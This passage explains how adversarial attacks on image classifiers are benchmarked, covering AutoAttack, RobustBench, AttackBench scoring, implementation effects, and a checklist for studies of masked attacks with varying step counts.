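AutoAttack standardises the attack by fixing its settings, so researchers do not have to choose them. It combines versions of Auto-PGD with the FAB attack and the Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradients. Its standard versions limit the size of the change but allow it to cover the whole image, with no option for a mask or a pixel budget. Sparse-AutoAttack adds a pixel budget but not a mask.

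A researcher could add a mask without rewriting the attacks, by placing a small function in front of the network. It would replace any attacked image z with

x + M ⊙ (z − x)

before the network sees it. Changes outside the mask then have no effect, and the chain rule sets their gradients to zero. The function must pair each attacked image with its own original, even after the attack has dropped other images from the batch. The final image must also pass through the function before anyone measures its size or saves it.

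RobustBench standardises the testing of defences by running AutoAttack at fixed perturbation limits, such as ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Its leaderboard covers more than 120 models, and *VanillaBench* (2026) calls it the most widely used benchmark of its kind. RobustBench generally admits only networks that have useful gradients, give the same answer every time and do not run an optimisation loop to classify an image. Since a defence might resist AutoAttack but not other attacks, it also accepts results from attacks designed for a specific network.

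RobustBench covers L∞ and L2 limits and common corruptions such as fog, but it has no ranking for masked attacks or pixel budgets, and its existing ranking is no substitute for one. The table compares the L∞ accuracies that Croce and colleagues list for five CIFAR-10 networks with the results under sparse-AutoAttack from Yan and Lau.

| Network, by first author of its paper | AutoAttack, ε = 8/255 | Sparse-AutoAttack, 20 pixels |
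|---|---|---|
| Cui, WideResNet-28-10 | 67.73% | 5.6% |
| Wang, WideResNet-28-10 | 67.31% | 5.2% |
| Gowal, ResNet-18 | 58.50% | 6.3% |
| Debenedetti, XCiT-S12 | 56.14% | 8.9% |
| Sehwag, ResNet-18 | 55.54% | 7.6% |

The two networks with the highest accuracy under AutoAttack had the lowest accuracy under the pixel budget. The sparse-attack results come from only 1,000 or 2,000 images, so some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance, but being robust to faint changes clearly did not make these networks robust to a few large changes.

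AttackBench standardises comparisons by limiting each attack to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. It keeps the best image found, even if the attack would have returned a later one. It then plots robust accuracy against perturbation budget and compares the area under each attack's curve with the area under an ideal curve, which uses the smallest successful change that any tested attack found for each image.

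Suppose a network has 90% accuracy on unaltered images and the ideal curve reaches zero at a budget of 30. An attack with no effect would have an area under its curve of 0.9 × 30 = 27. If the ideal area is 6 and the attack's area is 9, the attack scores (27 − 9) / (27 − 6), or 86%. The final score is the average over networks.

AttackBench covers 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine networks. On CIFAR-10 with L∞ limits, FGSM scored 62.9% and its iterated form 94.6%. FGSM used about 60 passes per image and the iterated attack nearly 2,000, so these scores do not compare the two at equal compute.

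An attack's implementation can affect its score as much as the choice of attack. With L1 limits on CIFAR-10, the original version of Auto-PGD scored 90.9%, while another library's version scored about 26%. The second version started five runs instead of one and used up its passes too early. With L∞ limits on ImageNet, the original version scored 39.1% and a different library's version scored 97.0%. Cinà and colleagues observed that these two versions used different losses.

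AttackBench has limited coverage of restricted attacks. It tests no fixed masks, and its L0 ranking counts changed values rather than pixels. The ranking includes sigma-zero (which scored 98.4% on CIFAR-10) and PGD-0 (66.7%) but omits Sparse-PGD. It also omits Sparse-RS because the benchmark covers only gradient-based attacks. Sigma-zero's high score therefore shows only that it came close to the best of five attacks.

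### A checklist for varying the mask and the step count

A study that varies one of these while holding the other fixed cannot show whether smaller masks need more steps. One that varies both should do the following:

- Run every mask size with every step count, including one step, and repeat this for several values of ε.
- Give each mask's shape and exact share of the pixels, say whether it selects pixels or channels, and include random masks of the same size.
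- State the step size, and whether it stays fixed or shrinks as the number of steps grows.
- Use the same images and the same success criterion throughout, and record the first step at which the network misclassifies each image.
- Repeat the doubling test for each mask size, since a step count that is enough for the whole image may be too low for a small region.
- Report forward and backward passes per image, both the maximum and the average, and include all restarts.
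- Tune each condition equally, on images kept out of the final test.
- Run a gradient-free attack under the same masks.
- Convert every successful image to 8 bits, then check again that the network misclassifies it and that the change respects the mask and ε.
- Give L0, L2 and L∞ alongside any similarity score, averaged over images that all the compared attacks broke.
- For the main comparisons, report how many images only one attack broke, with the exact McNemar p-value and the spread over seeds.
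- Publish the result for each image, so that others can pool runs or repeat the tests.
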